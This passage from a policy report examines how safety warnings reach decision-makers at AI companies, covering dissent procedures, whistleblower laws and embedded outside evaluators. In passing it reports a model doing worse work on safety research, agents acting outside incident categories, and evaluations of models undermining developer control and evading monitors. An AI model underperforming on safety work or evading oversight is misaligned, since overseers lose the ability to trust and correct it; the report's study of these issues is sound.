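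Government agencies don't seem especially candid either. In a 2013 survey, only a third of Federal Reserve employees thought it was safe to speak up and challenge things. Boyatt's memo stayed secret for decades, while OpenAI took eleven weeks to publish its finding that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research.

The argument about speed is fairly strong, though the long delays were partly a choice. The NRC used to have staff review dissents on top of their normal work, and NASA lets people argue an urgent case orally, without writing a memo. The argument about candour is harder to judge because much of the evidence against the agencies comes from their own surveys. No frontier developer is known to have published a comparable survey, so staff at these companies could be more afraid to speak up than the NRC's without outsiders knowing.

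Some former officials told POGO that few people use the formal channels because they can disagree informally, while others said people are afraid to use them or think it would be futile. King said that the vast majority of the NRC's thousands of decisions each year never reach the formal process, which fits either explanation.

No known study has measured government agencies and AI companies on the same scale. Such a study would be fairly easy to start. For years the US government has asked its employees whether they can report a suspected violation of a law or rule without fear of reprisal. AI companies could ask their staff the same question, add one about dangers that break no rule, and let an outside body publish the answers.

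### What an AI company could copy

The most useful practice for AI companies to copy is the requirement to answer every dissenter in writing. The answer should address the danger, give the reasons for the decision and arrive by a fixed date. Suppose a company receives 200 concerns a year, as in the earlier invented example, and each answer takes two days of work. Answering them all would take 400 working days, or about two full-time staff. If a three-person panel also reviewed each of the 20 most serious concerns, with each member spending ten days on it, the company would need roughly three more staff. A company with thousands of employees could easily afford this.

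A joint memo like NASA's would also help AI companies, because both sides have to agree on the facts before they argue. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), papers that go to the commissioners should include significant dissents. An AI company could likewise include dissents in the file its chief executive reads before approving a launch. This would help prevent a repeat of Challenger, when the senior officials who approved the shuttle launch had not been told of engineers' objections. The company could also let dissenters raise concerns through a colleague who keeps their names secret, as the NRC does, although people in a small team might still guess who they were.

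Creating a technical authority would be a bigger change. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gives advice, and managers can decide without it. A technical authority would have its own budget and could block a launch that broke a safety requirement until someone more senior overruled it in writing. The chief executive would still make the final decision, as Griffin did at NASA, but couldn't later claim not to have known about the objection.

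Lawyers might object that written answers would become evidence in lawsuits. Agencies have less of this problem because they already have to keep records and release many of them. A company could accept the risk, but it can't give its staff outside protections, such as an inspector general with legal powers or an independent board that can reverse a dismissal. It could hire an ombudsman and promise not to interfere, but a founder who controls the company could break that promise if the ombudsman sided with a dissenter.

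## Whether legal protection and outside evaluators help warnings get through

A company can break its promises to dissenters, so employees and campaigners have looked for outside help. Legislators have written whistleblower laws, and several companies now let outside evaluators work in their offices. Campaigners have pressed companies to publish their internal reporting policies, which makes the promises in them harder to drop quietly.

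These remedies help with different steps in a warning's path, but none of them ensures that an executive will act on it. A whistleblower law mainly helps with the third step, telling someone, because it makes retaliation riskier for the company. A good reporting policy can also help with the fourth, carrying the warning to a person who can decide. Evaluators can notice and interpret dangers themselves, and sometimes tell the public.

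In the earlier invented calculation, each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time and about 33% of correct warnings got through. If a law raised the chance that employees speak up to 95%, the total would be

0.8⁴ × 0.95 ≈ 0.39

Managers might also pass on more warnings if they felt safer. If that step also rose to 95%, the total would reach 46%, so more than half of correct warnings would still have no effect even under a very effective law.

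### California's SB 53

The most specific protection for AI employees in the United States is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee who reports that a developer hasn't followed its framework may be protected too. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it isn't clear what counts as a violation.

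The act's definitions are narrow:

- It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.
- A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be involved in one of several listed ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.
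- The employee may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel that lets these employees report anonymously. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone the report accuses. This is probably the most useful part of the act, because a middle manager can't tone down a report that goes to the board. Illinois's SB 315 has matching provisions on retaliation and the internal channel, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from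 technology.

The act doesn't require a company to agree with a warning. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring were telling people with authority over them, which the act allows, and nobody has reported that OpenAI punished them, but the executives said no. If the employees had used an anonymous channel of the kind SB 53 requires, they would at least have received monthly updates, and the directors would have seen the complaint within about three months.

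The act would have given less help to the employees who wanted to alert police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The shooter killed eight people, far below the act's threshold of 50, and staff who review violent messages may not count as covered employees. A separate California law protects workers who report suspected violations of any law, but OpenAI may not have broken any law by not alerting police.

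Before California passed SB 53, a group of academics advising the governor pointed out that many whistleblower laws protect only people who report violations of law (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). An employee might therefore be unprotected when reporting that a company released a model without following its own safety policy, which could be dangerous but legal. The academics suggested that legislators consider protecting anyone who reports a risk in good faith, an idea they borrowed from cybersecurity. SB 53 does this for catastrophic dangers but not for smaller ones.

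SB 53 protects employees, so a contractor hired to attack a model's safeguards may have no claim under it. Extending legal protection to contractors would improve accountability but require companies to set up more reporting channels. The act also doesn't list outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell. A researcher whose employer objects to their conversations with METR, as OpenAI reportedly did with Tomek Korbak, would need some other legal ground for protection.

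### Whether employees win these cases

An employee who sues under SB 53 has to show that the warning contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the warning. This rule favours employees, but similar wording elsewhere hasn't guaranteed that they win.

Congress used much the same rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies. The law professor Richard Moberly examined the act's first three years in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007). Employees won 3.6% of the cases that the Labor Department's investigators decided and 6.5% of those that its judges decided on appeal. Many claims may have been weak, and strong cases often end in settlements, which the figures leave out. Moberly also found that officials read the law strictly and rejected many claims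 on the grounds that it did not cover the employee or the subject of the complaint. SB 53's definitions are narrow, so claims under it could fail for the same reasons.

A law can deter retaliation even if few employees win their cases, because companies dislike being sued. It also gives an employee something to cite in an argument with a manager. But a researcher deciding whether to speak up will probably think more about spending two years in litigation against a former employer than about the burden of proof.

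From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of covered employees' reports, which should give outsiders their first count. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also sued OpenAI. In November 2026 he blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He said 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, showed a loss of control. There is no public evidence that an employee's report under SB 53 contributed to the case, but employees now know that the official they may write to is interested in safety failures at AI developers.

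### Europe and Congress

Since August 2026, the European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Companies must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive also protects people who go to the press if official channels have failed or the public faces imminent danger. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the AI Act also gives people a right to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules.

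The European protection covers a wider range of people than California's, but it is narrower in that it depends on a breach of EU law. Most people who build frontier models work in the United States, where a European country's employment law would rarely help them. Google DeepMind's main office is in London, also outside the EU.

A proposed federal law in the United States would protect more safety warnings. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and members of the House introduced a matching bill. The Act would cover contractors and former employees, and would protect reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger wouldn't have to involve 50 casualties or a breach of another law. An employee who won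 a retaliation case could get their job back with double back pay, and the company couldn't force the case into private arbitration.

The bill has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, which may help, but the bill has already stalled despite support from both parties.

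### Published policies and their grades

Most employees who report wrongdoing try their employer first. In the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, about three-quarters of the people who received awards had raised the problem internally before going to the agency. So a company's own reporting channel probably matters in more cases than any law does.

In July 2025 a nonprofit called the AI Whistleblower Initiative launched a campaign asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The second stage was to get them to publish evidence that the policies worked, such as the number of reports, the outcomes and how much staff trusted the system. OpenAI was then the only large AI company that had published its policy, which it did after the scandal over its exit agreements. Anthropic has since published one. No frontier developer has published evidence that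 its policy works.

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in July 2026, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Staff scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, drawing on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on governance as a whole, which included their structure and their record of treating whistleblowers. These are the results for the five frontier developers:

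| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation of reports | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Average for the policy | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Grade for governance | B | C | C- | D+ | F |

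The companies did best on opening a reporting channel and worst on what happens after someone uses it. None scored above zero for measuring results or for watching for retaliation in the year after an investigation. Anthropic's policy was the best overall but scored zero for acknowledging a report within a week and for giving feedback within three months. OpenAI got full marks on both, but only two out of ten for protecting employees who report that the company has deceived outside evaluators or regulators, or suppressed safety results.

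Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers thought its conduct undermined the policy. An emergency arbitration ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, from disparaging the company or promoting her memoir about it. She faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Meta sought the ruling under a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. Her book isn't a warning about an AI model, and Meta can argue that it was only enforcing a contract. But the company also scored zero on whether it states that such agreements can't stop people from reporting safety problems, so a current employee has reason to wonder whether one could be enforced against them for doing so. Meta told the institute that it was writing a new procedure for anonymous reports about catastrophic AI risks.

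The reviewers also thought that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's treatment of whistleblowers fell short of the companies' own policies. They finished before the Hugging Face disclosure and before OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, so the grades reflect neither event.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored AI companies' safety frameworks on how far they committed the companies to a "speak-up culture". Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, got 90%, and Microsoft and xAI got 75%. OpenAI got 25%, and most of the others got 10% or less. Only Anthropic promised in its framework not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

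xAI scored 75% in Stelling and colleagues' study but 1 out of 10 in the Future of Life Institute's. Both scores may be fair. Stelling and colleagues looked for promises to protect whistleblowers, which xAI's framework makes, while the Future of Life Institute found no public policy explaining who would investigate a report or by when. OpenAI has the opposite pattern because its promises are in a separate policy that Stelling and colleagues didn't score.

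### Why staff can distrust a good policy

Evaluators give a policy points for containing a promise, but employees decide whether to trust it by watching what happens to colleagues. The cases they see are a biased sample, because everybody hears about it when the company fires someone who complained, while almost nobody hears when an engineer reports a problem confidentially and the company fixes it. Suppose 20 people use a reporting channel in a year, and 19 are satisfied but one loses their job. Their colleagues may know only about the person who lost their job.

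The promises may also fail to address what employees fear. People inside frontier developers told the AI Whistleblower Initiative that they didn't understand or trust their companies' reporting channels. One thought that using them was unlikely to lead to dismissal, but expected subtle, indirect consequences. Another felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedure worked. Milliken and colleagues' interviewees had similar worries.

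The Future of Life Institute suggests a better test, which is whether at least 70% of staff agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company's result might not match its governance grade or how thorough its policy is.

### Evidence from other fields

The largest study of company hotlines, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), is encouraging. It found that companies with more reports later had fewer fines and lawsuits and paid less. The study used more than a million reports from NAVEX, which runs hotlines for other companies. It covered roughly a thousand listed American companies and allowed for differences such as size. In a summary for *Harvard Business Review*, Stubben and Welch estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of reports, a typical difference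 between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

This supports Edmondson's finding in hospitals that many reports can be a good sign. But Stubben and Welch couldn't randomly choose which companies received more reports. A well-run company might both encourage staff to speak and give outsiders fewer reasons to sue, without the reports themselves preventing lawsuits. Every company in the study had bought a hotline from the same provider, so the results can't show what happens when a company gets its first one. Most hotline reports concern matters such as harassment, favouritism and expenses. Fewer lawsuits over those would be good for an AI company but wouldn't show that it would hear about an escaping model.

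Incident reporting has worked less well in hospitals. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department reported on 189 hospitals, all of which had incident reporting systems. Reviewers identified harm to patients from medical records and found that staff had reported about 14% of it. In most of the missed cases, staff hadn't thought the event was the kind they were supposed to report. This is a failure at the second step, interpreting a problem as a danger, and protection from retaliation would not have prevented it. OpenAI's on-call staff had a similar difficulty in June 2026, when the agents' behaviour didn't fit the company's usual categories of incident. Clear examples of what to report would probably help more with that problem than a stronger law.

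Rewards seem to bring out more warnings than protection alone. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, and auditors exposed 10%. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where a person who exposes fraud against the government can collect a share of the money recovered, compared with 14% in other industries.

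That is a large difference, although healthcare may differ in other ways and the researchers could count only the frauds that somebody exposed. The reward would also be hard to copy for AI warnings. A court can divide the dollar value of a false claim for payment, but a correct warning about a model may prevent a disaster that nobody can then prove would have happened. None of the American AI laws and bills described above offers a reward.

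### Outsiders inside the companies

Outside evaluators who can inspect a system can notice its faults without relying on an employee brave enough to report them. Bommasani and colleagues argue that outsiders are also more independent, have a wider range of backgrounds, and can find what a developer's own staff overlook. Until recently, most evaluators worked from outside the company, often with only a customer's access. Some developers' terms of service allowed them to ban people who tested their safeguards. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such work.

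Outside evaluators working under contract have also faced restrictions. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. OpenAI had given METR access to the model and its unedited reasoning, and had answered some questions.

METR got more freedom in a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier that year. The four companies let it test their most capable internal models for signs that AI agents could act against the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore tell how much the missing material matters without seeing it.

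Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with access close to that of an employee. By March 2026, METR had tried a version of this at Anthropic, where one of its researchers tested the company's system for monitoring AI agents. The resulting 26-page report went to Anthropic, and only some of METR's own staff received even a redacted copy (METR, 2026). Anthropic fixed some of the problems the researcher found. This kind of work mainly helps the company find problems, and the public learns little from it.

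METR and Redwood Research each sent one person into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and lent them devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary ten weeks after the visit ended, according to a Reuters article carried by CNA. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but they hadn't verified this.

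In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced in October that it had given this access to six METR staff, whom it compared to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto the reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

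OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers the work and the rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR will run two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
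- Transluce will check what OpenAI's own alignment tests miss.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

| Arrangement | Size and length | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, from July 2026 | Two people, three weeks | Code, documents and some technical staff | Broad summary only, and no right to disclose redactions independently |
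| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people | Close to an employee's | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and approved staff | OpenAI may request redactions, and Apollo may explain their effect |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six weeks on site | OpenAI's alignment tests | Findings for both OpenAI and the public |

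Apollo's terms are much better than those of the summer visit. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the limits of its own work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. For example, if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal.

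Critics compare the agreements with what Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal chat. She said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that an employee with so little access would find it hard to do their job. OpenAI replied that nobody has set standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but thought the company had retreated from Altman's pledge.

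### Safety teams and auditors by the end of the year

OpenAI presented the four agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the agreement with President Trump that has no legal force. Reuters reported the first deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

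This would be a real change for some of the companies, since Stelling and colleagues gave Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta 0% for internal audit. But the companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so they may choose them before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will check.

Even a thorough audit can fail to check whether correct warnings were rejected. In its framework, Anthropic had committed to an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its own procedures. Such a reviewer could confirm that staff had a hotline and that a committee met before each launch, without checking whether the committee had rejected a correct warning. To help with the last step of a warning's path, an auditor would need the kind of record of rejected warnings described earlier.

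### Can evaluators be independent?

The companies choose the evaluators, decide what they may examine and can end the arrangement, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied had promised in its framework not to interfere with outsiders' findings. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on training meant to stop models from scheming, which gives it useful expertise but also a reason to protect the relationship.

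An experiment in India shows how much such dependence can matter. Factories in Gujarat had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so they couldn't tell which one mattered most.

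Frontier developers could adopt part of this without a new law. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it needs developers' money less than an auditor in Gujarat did. But a developer can still refuse to give it access. Defenders of the present arrangements reply that an evaluator can resign publicly, which would damage the reputation of a company under public pressure. This works only while people are watching, as they have been since July. The independent audits required by Illinois's SB 315 are a stronger safeguard because a company can't cancel a legal duty after a bad report.

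Companies fear that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, according to the Reuters article. The same evaluator often works for several developers, and METR has staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

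Supervised visits, company devices and cooling-off periods reduce the risk of leaks, and frontier developers already accept a larger risk whenever a researcher leaves for a competitor. Federal law lets the bank examiners in Anthropic's comparison question a bank's officers under oath, and prosecutors can charge the examiners if they reveal confidential details about the bank's borrowers. A similar law for AI evaluators would better protect companies against leaks and remove their best reason for limiting access.

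The hardest problem is that outside evaluators may hear only what staff dare to tell them, though they can find some dangers without help. A person with access to OpenAI's systems in the spring of 2026 could, in principle, have listed which tests had no monitors, but outside evaluators would have needed permission to look. They might also have arrived too late, since OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after a period of broad internal use.

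To learn that an executive brushed aside a warning, an evaluator has to read the messages or talk to the person who sent them, because code and test results won't show it. At OpenAI, if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff, but an engineer who wants to complain about a vice-president won't be reassured by a rule that brings the company into the conversation.

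OpenAI has reason for the rule, since an unsupervised conversation could reveal secrets outside the agreed scope. But it could let any employee talk privately to an assessor about safety and still address most of that concern by keeping its right to check the published report for confidential details. California could then add approved evaluators to the list of people employees may take safety concerns to under SB 53.
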